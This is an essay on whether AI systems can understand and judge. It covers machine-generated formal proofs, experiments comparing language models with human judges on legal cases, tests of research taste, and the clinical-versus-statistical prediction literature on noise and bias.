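Computers now produce verified proofs far faster than people find such pictures. Most of them use Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof written in its own formal language. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a polemic against automated proving, argues that a proof no human can read transmits a single bit, verified or not verified. This understates how useful one bit can be. Mathematicians had proved many theorems on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and one bit was enough to make them all unconditional.

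Still, knowing only whether a theorem is true leaves out a lot. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) imagines that a machine had produced a valid but opaque proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990. Mathematicians would then have known that Fermat was right, but would have lacked the ideas about modularity that made the real proof important. According to *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026), the philosopher and logician Jeremy Avigad has suggested that some formal proofs may give a different kind of understanding from the one mathematicians usually look for. The paper accepts this but argues that formal correctness is still not enough.

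Even a formally verified true-or-false answer needs someone who understands the question. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI that wrongly assumes the numbers in Fermat's Last Theorem may be zero. It could then produce a formally certified proof that the theorem is false. The proof assistant Lean would have checked the proof correctly, but a person would have to notice that the proof was of the wrong statement.

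### From certificate to explanation

In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which its research system had found using a non-public Anthropic model. The conjecture is about polynomials whose inputs are bits (0 or 1) and whose values lie between 0 and 1. A bit's influence is the squared change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips, averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives the example 0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃. Flipping the fourth bit always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25, and no other bit has an influence above 0.02.

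The conjecture says that if such a polynomial has low degree and varies appreciably, at least one bit must have substantial influence, however many bits there are. This would limit quantum computers, because the probability that a quantum computer answers yes after a few looks at its input is a low-degree polynomial in the input's bits. An ordinary computer could read the most influential bit, then the most influential remaining one, and so on until the polynomial hardly varied. It could then estimate the probability that the quantum computer would answer yes. So on yes-or-no questions about random inputs, a quantum computer would not need exponentially fewer looks than an ordinary one.

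A reader who has followed this understands why the conjecture matters for quantum computers, but not why it is true. Scott Aaronson, who had posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, was briefly in the same position. He knew it was true by testimony, partly from a machine. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he had not yet understood the proof but believed it because Lean had certified it and human experts had gone through it and understood it.

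The experts were Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), whose exposition, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, is dated one day after PSI's announcement. They organized the proof around four main steps and connected each to earlier work. They also proved a weaker version, with worse exponents, to bring out the key ideas. A certificate can't show why anyone would accept worse exponents for a clearer argument. Blanc and colleagues gave an overview, picked out the key steps and recast the argument in other terms, all of which Avigad has listed among the abilities that show a person understands a proof.

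They also used Anthropic's public models while working to understand the proof, so AI systems helped people follow a result that AI systems had produced and few people could follow. Something similar happened with the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to some problems. OpenAI released a proof of it on October 6, 2026, among 372 results. The next day, Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently humans had understood almost none of the proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward the conjecture for many years and found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Aaronson later wrote in *Podcast about the Topic* that she had studied it with several colleagues and GPT-6 Astra, and probably understood it as well as anyone. By early November she was explaining it in talks.

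The proof of the Riemann hypothesis may take much longer to understand. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on November 20 as 17.4 million lines of Lean, but held back the written paper, which is about 60,000 pages long. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the organizations behind Lean and its main library confirmed the proof a day later. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects that mathematicians will need years to reconstruct the ideas and won't be satisfied until they have.

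*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) suggests that when people had to read a proof to confirm it, they came to understand it in the process, whereas an exact automated checker can confirm a proof without anyone understanding it. This is partly right, but checking a proof by hand never guaranteed understanding. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow recalls that as a student in 1985 he checked every step of a difficult proof by hand. His adviser then asked for the intuition behind it. "I had nothing", Fortnow writes. He only really understood the result years later, after he and a colleague had written a different proof.

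### A conference that asks for understanding

Researchers can now submit important results that they don't understand. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 because of this. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that such authors probably couldn't explain their result or identify the natural next steps, and that having speakers who can't answer basic questions doesn't help. The conference limits each author to five papers and publishes all submissions under their authors' names. It received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years and now lists 1,665.

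Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the main ideas. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but a human author has to give the talk, and it should reflect the authors' own understanding. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, even if its theorem is correct and important.

The video probably won't reveal much about whether an author understands the paper, because the author could rehearse an explanation that a language model wrote. A short live conversation with a few "what if" questions would be harder to fake, but 1,665 of them would be hard to arrange. The rule could also keep out a true result that other people would have gone on to understand. But the conference exists partly so that researchers can learn from each other, so it is worth insisting that authors understand their papers.

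### Illusions of understanding, and opaque models that help

Mathematicians know they don't understand the Riemann proof. In other sciences, a lack of understanding may be harder to notice. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warn in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) that AI could lead scientists to produce more and understand less. They describe three illusions. When their tools predict a phenomenon well, scientists may think they understand it more deeply than they do. They may think they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit the tools. And they may think a tool has no standpoint, though it reflects its training data and the views of the people who built it.

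Some experimental evidence suggests the first illusion is real. In 2016 Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb told people about invented natural phenomena. People said they understood a phenomenon better if they had read that scientists understood it, though they had learned nothing about how it worked. The effect went away when they were told that the scientists were keeping their explanation secret. So people seem to confuse access to an explanation with having one, and a language model gives them access to a great many. But Messeri and Crockett were describing risks, and their evidence was mostly about how people rely on other people. That evidence doesn't show how often working scientists fall for these illusions, and mathematicians in 2026 have mostly avoided them.

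In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that opaque models can help us understand the world. She thinks the obstacle is usually weak evidence connecting a model to the world, which she calls link uncertainty, and that it matters much less whether anyone can follow the model's inner workings. A neural network that detects skin cancer from photographs can add to doctors' understanding because they already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is connected with the disease. Sullivan contrasts it with a network that guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Its developers suggested that hormones before birth explained the result, but there was little evidence for that link, so the model's success did not help anyone understand orientation.

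Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (2022) that this depends on what one means by understanding, and that Sullivan is right in a weak sense of the word. But to explain *why* a particular mole is malignant, we would need to know what the network is detecting, and its opacity hides this. Their reply seems correct, but Sullivan's point is still useful because an opaque model can show researchers where there is something to explain, and they can then explain it by other means.

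Sullivan's argument also counts against some transparent systems. Even if the welfare agency published all six weights in its risk score and a caseworker could do the sum by hand, he would learn nothing about why people report late unless someone had investigated how those six facts are connected with lateness. He might learn more from the opaque clustering program that grouped together people whose relatives read their letters, if he phoned some of those people and asked them why.

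## Whether a machine can judge

A network that detects skin cancer can help doctors understand the disease, but it makes no difference to the network whether a patient lives. Brian Cantwell Smith thought this was why such systems can't judge. If he was right, judging differs from calculation, a conclusion Kant's regress argument couldn't establish.

### Smith on reckoning and judgment

Smith made this argument in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence: Reckoning and Judgment* (2019). His friend Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, quotes the book at length in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*. Smith defines judgment as "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action" and suited to the situation. By "dispassionate" he means fair and open-minded, not indifferent. His definition is stricter than the ordinary one, under which an official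 who carelessly decides a case that no rule settles has still judged it.

Reckoning, by contrast, is processing representations without any commitment to the world they represent. Smith applied the term to both main kinds of AI. Early programs drew long chains of inference from a few statements, such as that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man. Deep learning systems draw short inferences from a huge number of weakly related details, such as the pixels in a photograph. Smith thought the newer systems worked better because the world doesn't come divided into objects. People divide it up, or "register" it, as he put it, according to their interests, culture and projects. For example, a logger may register a row of oaks as timber, and a house buyer may register it as a view.

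Smith's own short version of the argument, Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, sets several conditions for a system that judges:

1. It is directed toward the world itself, not just toward the representations it receives.
2. It can tell how things are from how they appear, and it treats the world as the authority when the two conflict.
3. It questions its own categories, and looks for better ones when they don't make sense of the situation.
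4. Something is at stake for it. It is vulnerable to real threats and cares whether it is right, or, in a phrase Smith took from the philosopher John Haugeland, it has to "give a damn".

If Smith seemed to see his coffee cup leap two inches into the air, he wouldn't believe it. He would suspect that he had blinked or that someone had jostled the desk, and would look for the mistake. A caseworker would also look for a mistake if a claimant whose file lists her as having died in March were standing at his counter in May. A system that calculates risk scores would still score her from the file, without checking for a mistake.

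Smith also asks why we leave children in the care of adults. A child left in charge who has let something terrible happen may protest that he did everything he was told. No list of instructions covers everything that matters, so parents want someone who cares more about the child than about following instructions.

Smith was terrified that people would rely on reckoning systems in situations that call for judgment, and that they would be so impressed by reckoning that they would come to expect human thought to resemble it. The second fear is close to Weizenbaum's worry about people's image of themselves.

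### Is the standard too high?

Most people don't meet Smith's standard most of the time. A caseworker with forty files may trust the file over the claimant, accept whatever categories are on the form, and care mainly about getting home. Smith granted that people fall short, and called judgment the standard to which human thinking should aspire. But he wanted to keep reckoning systems away from tasks that need judgment, and the ideal alone doesn't justify that policy. Keeping a person in charge guarantees only that somebody could judge. To justify the policy, an agency would also have to know how often its officials actually judge, how well, and whether their failures are worse than the machine's.

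Smith also gives no criterion for telling which tasks need judgment. Adding up a claimant's wages doesn't, and deciding whether she had good cause does, but much official work falls in between. People also tend to think less of a task once machines do it well. In the eighteenth century, people saw feats of mental arithmetic as signs of genius, and the Marquis de Condorcet thought calculation was the basis of all intellectual work. After machines took over calculation, people came to see it as mindless.

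One possible criterion is that political questions need judgment and technical ones need only reckoning. This has some appeal, since the public, not an analyst, should decide how bad it is to penalize a blameless claimant. But it would exempt few decisions about people from judgment, because almost all of them contain a political question.

A utilitarian might reject the distinction. If the right action is the one with the best overall consequences, finding it is a difficult calculation, and a system with enough data could get it right without caring about anything. Smith assumes a more existentialist ethics, in which it matters that whoever decides is personally committed, but he doesn't defend it against rivals such as utilitarianism.

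The change that Smith feared began before AI. Horkheimer complained of something similar in 1947, and welfare offices were reducing people to categories on paper forms long before they had computers. Machines may be able to do so much official work because institutions had already turned it into reckoning. Smith could still be right that AI makes the problem worse, but it would be hard to separate the software's effect from that of the institution using it.

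### What could count as evidence?

Smith wrote that neither deep learning nor any successor proposed at the time would lead to genuine intelligence. Mitchell thinks this still holds for language models, because people have already registered the world for them and given them the results as text. She illustrates what is missing with a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. After seeing all the exhibits, he opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors.

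ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, tests a small part of judgment. When the benchmark came out, every leading AI system scored below 1 percent, according to R&D World, though people could solve all the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9 percent when it also kept its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. It worked out the mechanics of each game, wrote them down as logical rules, and invented a shorthand to track them.

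This is good evidence against the view that models can only use categories people have given them, but weaker evidence against Smith, who had already granted that AI was learning to register things for itself in games. A game is also a small world that somebody has finished designing, so nothing outside that design can come up in it.

Office work provides other evidence. A language model given the file of the claimant who died in March and visited in May would very probably point out the contradiction. It would only be comparing records, but so would a caseworker who never leaves his desk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model asks questions when the answer could change the outcome, and waits for the user before consequential decisions. A model that did this reliably would be behaving as though it knew its instructions were incomplete.

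None of this could show that anything is at stake for a model. Mitchell believes, though she doesn't present it as a finding, that language models talk about their beliefs and desires without having any, because they have no self for which anything could be at stake. If no behavior could count against this view, a welfare office can't use it to predict what will go wrong. The view is more useful if it is treated as a prediction that a system that cares about nothing will tend to apply a rule without noticing that the result is unjust, or keep using a category that doesn't fit. Several experiments on legal cases come close to testing this.

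### A war crimes appeal

In 2016 the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn gave 31 US federal judges an appeal based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The trial court had convicted a general of aiding and abetting atrocities committed by an army he supported. The appeal was about whether the prosecution had to prove he had "specifically directed" his help toward the crimes.

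Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. Some judges received an earlier ruling that required specific direction, which favored the general, while others received one that did not. In some versions the general was a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, and in others he was a Serb who mocked the tribunal. His later conduct had little or no legal relevance, though one could argue that remorse is a clue to what he had intended.

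In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the same appeal 25 times in each of the four versions. The clearest difference came when the precedent supported conviction and the general was sympathetic: GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, but only about 40 percent of the judges did. Across all four versions, GPT-4o's rulings depended on the precedent and not the general's character, while the judges' rulings depended on his character and not the precedent. The judges even upheld more convictions when the precedent favored reversing them, though that may be chance, since there were so few judges.

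GPT-4o followed precedent only in a relative sense. It still upheld about three quarters of the convictions when the precedent favored reversal, perhaps because appeal courts usually uphold convictions. It also worked from summaries, because the full documents were too long for it. But most of the newer models Posner and Saran tried, some of which read the full documents, also decided more like a group of 91 law students, who had followed the precedent, than like the judges.

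Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. When they told it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account, it mentioned the general's reconciliation work but dismissed it. When they told it to decide as a legal realist, someone who holds that judges do and sometimes should depart from legal rules for moral or practical reasons, it upheld the conviction again and defended the precedent on moral and practical grounds. It plausibly predicted how five fictional judges with different philosophies would rule, but it upheld the conviction every time it was told to adopt one of those philosophies itself. The general's character affected the result under only one prompt, which asked GPT-4o to assess the trial court as a scholar would.

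### A car accident

Klerman and Spamann (2024) used a more ordinary case. A woman was severely injured when her friend crashed the car, and a court valued her pain and other non-economic losses at $750,000. Under Nebraska law she would receive all of it, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000. The judges had to decide only which state's law applied.

In half of the versions, the court sat in Wyoming, whose simple rule is to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. In the others, it sat in South Dakota, whose looser standard is to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where the two friends lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which friend was more sympathetic.

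In the experiment, 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide the case. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) ran GPT-5 on the same materials 200 times and then tried other models.

| Who decided | Rulings that followed the law, on Klerman and Spamann's reading |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
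| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

Sympathy for either friend had no clear effect on decisions this time. Judges applied the cap in 31 percent of cases, though the law called for it in 46 percent, and they avoided it more under South Dakota's standard than under Wyoming's rule. Some judges may have misread the facts, such as where the plaintiff lived, while others seem to have wanted her to get full compensation. GPT-4o and both Llama models also showed some bias against applying the cap.

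As Posner and Saran point out, a judge who departed from Klerman and Spamann's reading in South Dakota may not have made an error. The shared home state is only one of several factors listed in the standard. One judge called the argument from it "trivial", noting that the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment had all taken place in Kansas. That judge was weighing the particulars, which standards are meant to encourage. GPT-5 chose the home state in all 100 of its South Dakota runs. This may be the best reading, but by giving the same answer every time, GPT-5 in effect turned the standard into another rule.

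The judges have less of an excuse for their errors in Wyoming, because placing a car accident under a rule about where accidents happen is about as plain a case of determining judgment as one could find. GPT-5 did it perfectly. Whatever else it may lack, GPT-5 can apply a clear rule to a case more reliably than hurried federal judges can.

### Does this make a better judge?

Posner and Saran doubt that a machine can judge. They argue that GPT-4o decided like law students, and that few people would want students to replace professional judges. Judges who sometimes depart from the rules can prevent absurd or unjust results and keep the public's confidence in the law. Models may not learn this because they are trained on opinions and textbooks, which mostly present what Posner and Saran call the "official story", that judges simply apply the law.

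The comparison with students is weaker than it looks. Students may be worse judges in general and still be better at following precedent. The judges in the war crimes case were more lenient toward a man who had behaved well afterward, even though the question was what the law required for a conviction, so it isn't obvious that they were correcting an injustice.

The car accident case is better evidence for the realists. Many people would say that a badly injured woman should receive everything the court thought her suffering was worth, and in 2019, after the experiment, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap as unconstitutional. But her friend, who would have had to pay roughly half of the $750,000, could fairly complain that the judges had been asked to decide which law applied, whether or not it was the better law.

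Formalism alone is not a sign of reckoning. The models followed the rules, as Smith would predict of systems that don't care about the outcome. But the law students followed the rules too, and things certainly matter to law students.

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, offer evidence that fits Smith's view better. In six experiments with about 50,000 decisions, they compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, on cases where following the rule conflicted with doing justice. People gave some weight to both. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and ignored the law when told to decide by justice. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents made little difference.

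These models did not question the frame they were given, even abandoning the law as soon as an instruction pointed the other way. A person told to "follow the law" can still notice that doing so would have a terrible result, and hesitate. Smith's condition that a system must question its own categories is about this kind of hesitation. In *AI and the Law*, Katz also describes experiments in which one party to a contract fell on hard times. People sometimes gave up their rights or shared the loss, but GPT-4o almost never shared a loss and treated strict enforcement as morally correct.

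All three models are more than a year old, and much stronger ones now exist. Katz and Zamir could reduce the rigidity somewhat by asking the models to predict what judges would do. So the results may reflect how developers trained a few models more than what any machine can do. In the car accident case, though, the stronger models were more rigid.

The models in Katz and Zamir's experiments also varied much less than people did, which is usually an advantage, but a consistent model can still disagree with every other model. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment on whether five AI systems would recommend breaking a contract to take a more profitable offer, if the person breaking it could fully compensate the other side. GPT-5 recommended breaking it 100 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 percent of the time. A court that adopted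 either model would get uniform advice, but whoever bought the software would have settled a dispute in the philosophy of contract, perhaps without knowing there was one. An article in Lawfare similarly argues that when judges use AI to interpret the US Constitution, the hard moral and political choices are still made, but in places where people may not notice them.

The evidence from criminal sentencing is more favorable. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared models' sentences with the judges' average sentence, and every model was closer to that average than the judges themselves were. Since nobody knows the correct sentence, the average is a reasonable benchmark. It reduces the effect of one judge's bad mood or odd theory of punishment, but it keeps any mistake that most judges share.

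### Judging research

In legal cases, a model can usually rely on doctrine to determine what matters. Researchers choosing between two projects have no such doctrine, so research is a good place to look for judgment without rules. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

Baig and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write the proposals, and asked researchers to score each one from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only scores that a researcher was strongly confident in, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60 percent of the time, against an estimated 77 percent for other researchers. Most models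 did little better than chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at general agent tasks.

Researchers also found this hard. Their agreement with each other was only 53 percent before the discussions. Discussion and the confidence filter together raised it to 68 percent. Some of the improvement may have come from considering other standpoints, which Arendt thought makes people's judgments more widely valid. Some of it came from correcting mistakes, because a few researchers had misread a proposal the first time.

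The gap between 60 and 77 percent is uncertain because, with so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about 10 percentage points. Fable 5 scored higher, at 69 percent, on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. When both answered the same question, models may have given too much weight to how directly each proposal answered it. A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

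Other tests have found similar weaknesses, however. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by language models with the work of human research communities. The models often picked the same problems as people but much less often the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the AI ones furthest behind the human ones on their chances of success. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested 14 models on choices that come up during long tasks. They were right about 51 percent of the time on research choices but scored only 36 percent on one type of engineering choice, so the weakness isn't confined to research.

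These results look bad for the models, especially since AI systems were proving famous conjectures in the same months. A system can use a proof checker to find out whether it has succeeded, but it has no comparable way to check whether a project is worth starting. Smith would expect reckoning to reach its limit at roughly that point. But *TASTE* and *IdeaTaste* both use people's preferences as the standard, so a model with better taste than the researchers would also lose points. To find out whether a model's taste was better or worse, somebody would have to carry out both projects in each pair and see which one people learned more from. That would be slow and expensive, and a good idea could still fail through bad luck.

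### The right ruling for the wrong reason

Suppose that a machine did always reach the ruling a good judge would reach. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that we still shouldn't want it as a judge. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The parties to a case are owed a decision that rests on reasons that justify it.
2. An AI system predicts what a good judge would decide from correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts.
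3. A pattern of syntax does not justify a ruling.
4. So even a system whose predictions were always right would not give the parties what they are owed.

Some evidence for the second premise comes from outside the law. Researchers had six language models and a group of non-experts follow the same procedure for rating how reliable news outlets are. The models' ratings largely agreed with those of professional raters, but the models seemed to use different criteria from the non-experts and to rely more on associations between words. They also tended to mistake the form of a text for a sign of reliability. The researchers call the danger "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that arises when plausible text takes the place of checking. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers inferred the criteria from what the models wrote, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its rating.

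Posner raises the same doubt about models' legal opinions in a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. But his experiments give reason to doubt human judges' opinions too. In the war crimes case, the general's character influenced the judges, yet none of them mentioned sympathy in explaining their rulings. Three of the 31 wrote explanations that supported the opposite ruling. In the car accident case, most opinions didn't mention how the cap would affect the plaintiff. If a ruling is acceptable only when the stated reasons produced it, many human rulings are unacceptable too.

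Afrouzi could reply that a judge moved by a defendant's remorse is at least responding to something about the defendant, while a machine responds only to text. That is a real difference, but the experiments allow a more exact test of whether a ruling rests on a legal reason. Such a ruling should change when the facts behind the reason change, and stay the same when irrelevant facts change. GPT-5's rulings did this in all eight versions of the car accident. In Wyoming they changed with the place of the accident, in South Dakota they changed with the friends' home state, and in neither did they depend on which friend was more likable. Correlations in legal texts may well have produced this ability, but the rulings followed the facts that the law treats as reasons more closely than the judges' rulings did.

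GPT-4.1 is an example of what worries Afrouzi, because it always applied the law of the friends' home state, regardless of the court's own rule. It would have looked like a perfect judge to anyone who tested it only in South Dakota, but it was wrong every time in Wyoming. A correct ruling can therefore rest on the wrong ground, and nobody can tell from the ruling alone. This is a reason to test systems on varied cases, but it doesn't prove that no system could pass. Afrouzi may also want somebody who can answer for the reasons afterward, but that argument is about responsibility and would apply even to a machine that reasoned exactly as a good judge does.

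The welfare office could run the same kind of test on its language model. It could change one detail at a time in the file on the late report, such as the brother's illness, the conversation at the counter or the claimant's name, and see which changes alter the draft. It could test its caseworkers the same way, though they would probably realize after a few files that they were being tested.

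## The case for letting the calculation decide

A formula would probably predict who will report late again better than the welfare office's caseworkers would. Psychologists have compared experts with formulas for almost a century, and the formulas have done as well or better in nearly every comparison. Defenders of formulas conclude that officials who insist on their own judgment make avoidable mistakes that harm other people.

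### Clinical and statistical prediction

The psychologist Paul Meehl started the modern debate with *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which compared two ways of predicting, for example, whether a prisoner will break parole. In the clinical method, someone reads the facts about the prisoner and forms an overall impression. In the statistical method, a formula combines the facts in the same way for every prisoner. The facts can include a psychiatrist's hunch about the prisoner's character, because Meehl was asking only how best to combine them. He found about 20 studies that had compared the two methods, and in all of them the formula did as well as the clinicians or better.

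One objection was that the contest between clinician and formula is artificial, because a good clinician uses both methods. Grove (2005), in *Clinical versus statistical prediction*, credits Meehl with showing that the problem is real. If the formula predicts that a man will break parole and the clinician predicts that he won't, the prison has to choose between the two predictions.

Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes Meehl's 1996 preface, where Meehl wrote that later studies "tended overwhelmingly to come out in the same way". Grove and colleagues had by then collected 136 of them, on subjects from medical diagnosis to success at work, and Meehl wrote that no more than 5 percent favored the clinician. The meta-analysis that Grove and colleagues published in 2000 was slightly more favorable to clinicians. Depending on how they counted, formulas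 were substantially more accurate in 33 to 47 percent of the studies and clinicians in 6 to 16 percent. On average, formulas were about 10 percent more accurate. More experienced clinicians did no better against the formulas, and clinicians did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person. A later meta-analysis of 67 studies of mental health practitioners found a similar advantage for formulas, about 13 percent in the most stringent comparisons.

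So experts are rarely more accurate than the formula, but they often match it. When they do, an agency may reasonably choose the formula because it is cheaper. Someone who fears the erosion of human judgment could take the same result as a reason to keep the caseworker, who can then go on practicing judgment without any loss of accuracy.

### Why a crude formula can beat an expert

The formulas in these studies were mostly linear models, weighted sums like the one behind the welfare office's risk score. Normally a statistician fits the weights to past cases. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Dawes (1979) examined what happens without this fitting. Dawes put the facts on a common scale, made sure that each counted in the right direction (good grades in an applicant's favor, for instance), and then gave them all equal weights or weights drawn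 at random.

The table shows how closely each set of predictions matched what happened. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| What they predicted | Experts or other judges | Formula copying the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether psychiatric patients were neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' first-year grades (judges at Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
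| Students' first-year grades (judges at Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Professors' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

In the last row, the judges were the admissions committee, and the formula added a test score, a grade average and a measure of how selective the student's college was. The committee's 0.19 is shaky because Dawes could compare its ratings for only 23 of the 111 students. But the pattern is the same in every row.

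For the second column of numbers, researchers fitted a linear formula to each judge's own predictions and then used the formula in place of the judge. The formula did better than the judge, although it had no information that the judge lacked. Formulas with random weights did about as well, so the judges' particular weights contributed very little. This undercut the researchers' first explanation, that the formula captured the judge's expertise without the judge's inconsistency. The formulas did well because they used relevant facts, counted them in the right direction and weighed them the same way for everybody.

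The exact weights matter less than one might expect. If two facts are unrelated, a score that counts the first double has a correlation of 0.8 with a score that counts the second double, so the two scores rank most people in roughly the same order.

Dawes still thought people were essential, because they are "much better at selecting and coding information than they are at integrating it". In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each and then rated the overall severity. Their severity ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the recorded features did.

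Some of these formulas are very simple. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, retells Dawes's example of predicting whether a couple is happy by subtracting how often they argue from how often they have sex. In a sample of 42 couples, the result was positive for 28 of the 30 happy ones and negative for all 12 unhappy ones. The samples were small, and the counting can affect the answer, as when one woman decided to get a divorce after seeing her own totals.

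The philosophers Bishop and Trout draw the strongest conclusion from this literature. They write that experts would sometimes do better to give their cases to a formula "that a smart 8-year-old could solve" and then follow the child's answer.

### Noise

Experts do worse than calculation partly because they are inconsistent. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define this noise as unwanted variability in judgments that ought to agree. They define bias as the average error. Kahneman says in Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that he had studied bias all his life before he noticed how much insurance underwriters disagreed about identical cases. Their executives expected differences of about 10 percent, but the actual differences were about 55 percent.

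The most troubling example in an essay reposted by the Chile California Council is criminal sentencing. The essay describes a 1981 study in which 208 US federal judges chose sentences for the same 16 imaginary offenders. On average, the sentences chosen by two randomly picked judges differed by more than three and a half years. In *Noise in judicial decision-making*, Uhl and Pickett (2026) object that such studies use short descriptions and have no stakes for the judges. They looked instead at an exam for early-career judges in Poland, who spent six and a half hours on a sentencing task that affected their careers. The University of Cambridge presents the research as evidence that punishment is closer to roulette than to justice.

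Slides published by the National Academies divide noise into three types. Some judges are generally harsher than others (level noise). Judges also react differently to particular crimes and defendants (pattern noise), and the same judge may react differently to the same case on another day (occasion noise). Pattern noise is the largest of the three.

Bias and noise contribute to error in the same way:

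mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose the right sentence for a burglary is 4 years, and five judges who read the same file choose 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 years. Their average is 5 years, so their bias is 1 year. Noise is the standard deviation of the sentences, which measures how far they spread around their average. The sentences differ from that average by −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 years, and the squares of these differences average 8, which is the noise squared. The mean squared error is the bias squared plus the noise squared, so it should be 1 + 8 = 9. The judges' errors are −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5 years, and their squares do average 9.

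Now suppose a formula gives every such burglar 6 years.

| | Sentence in years | Bias² | Noise² | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five judges, one per defendant | 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Formula | 6 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Average of all five judges | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The formula has twice the judges' bias but less than half their average squared error. By that measure, it would be less accurate than the judges only if its bias were more than 3 years. Squaring gives large errors more weight, but the formula is more accurate even without it, since it is off by 2 years and the judges are off by 2.6 on average. Two of the five judges came closer to 4 years than the formula did, but a defendant can't choose to get one of them.

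The last row counts against using this argument to replace people. Averaging the judges removes the noise between them without any formula, and here it gives the best result, though it takes five judges. One person can instead guess twice and take the average, but according to research quoted in Hai-Jew (2023), in *Book review*, this brings only about a tenth of the benefit of asking someone else.

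Kahneman also wanted people to keep making some judgments. For simple judgments he recommended a rule or a checklist, such as the Apgar score that doctors use to assess newborns. For harder ones he wanted people to break the question into parts, assess each separately, and form an overall impression only at the end.

A low mean squared error can also hide an injustice, because a formula may be accurate for most defendants but consistently 2 years too harsh for those from one neighborhood. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, accepts that algorithms can encode discrimination, either in the facts they use or in what they predict, but argues that well-built ones could reduce it. An agency can at least test a formula on thousands of files for such a pattern, which is much harder to find in a single judge's decisions.

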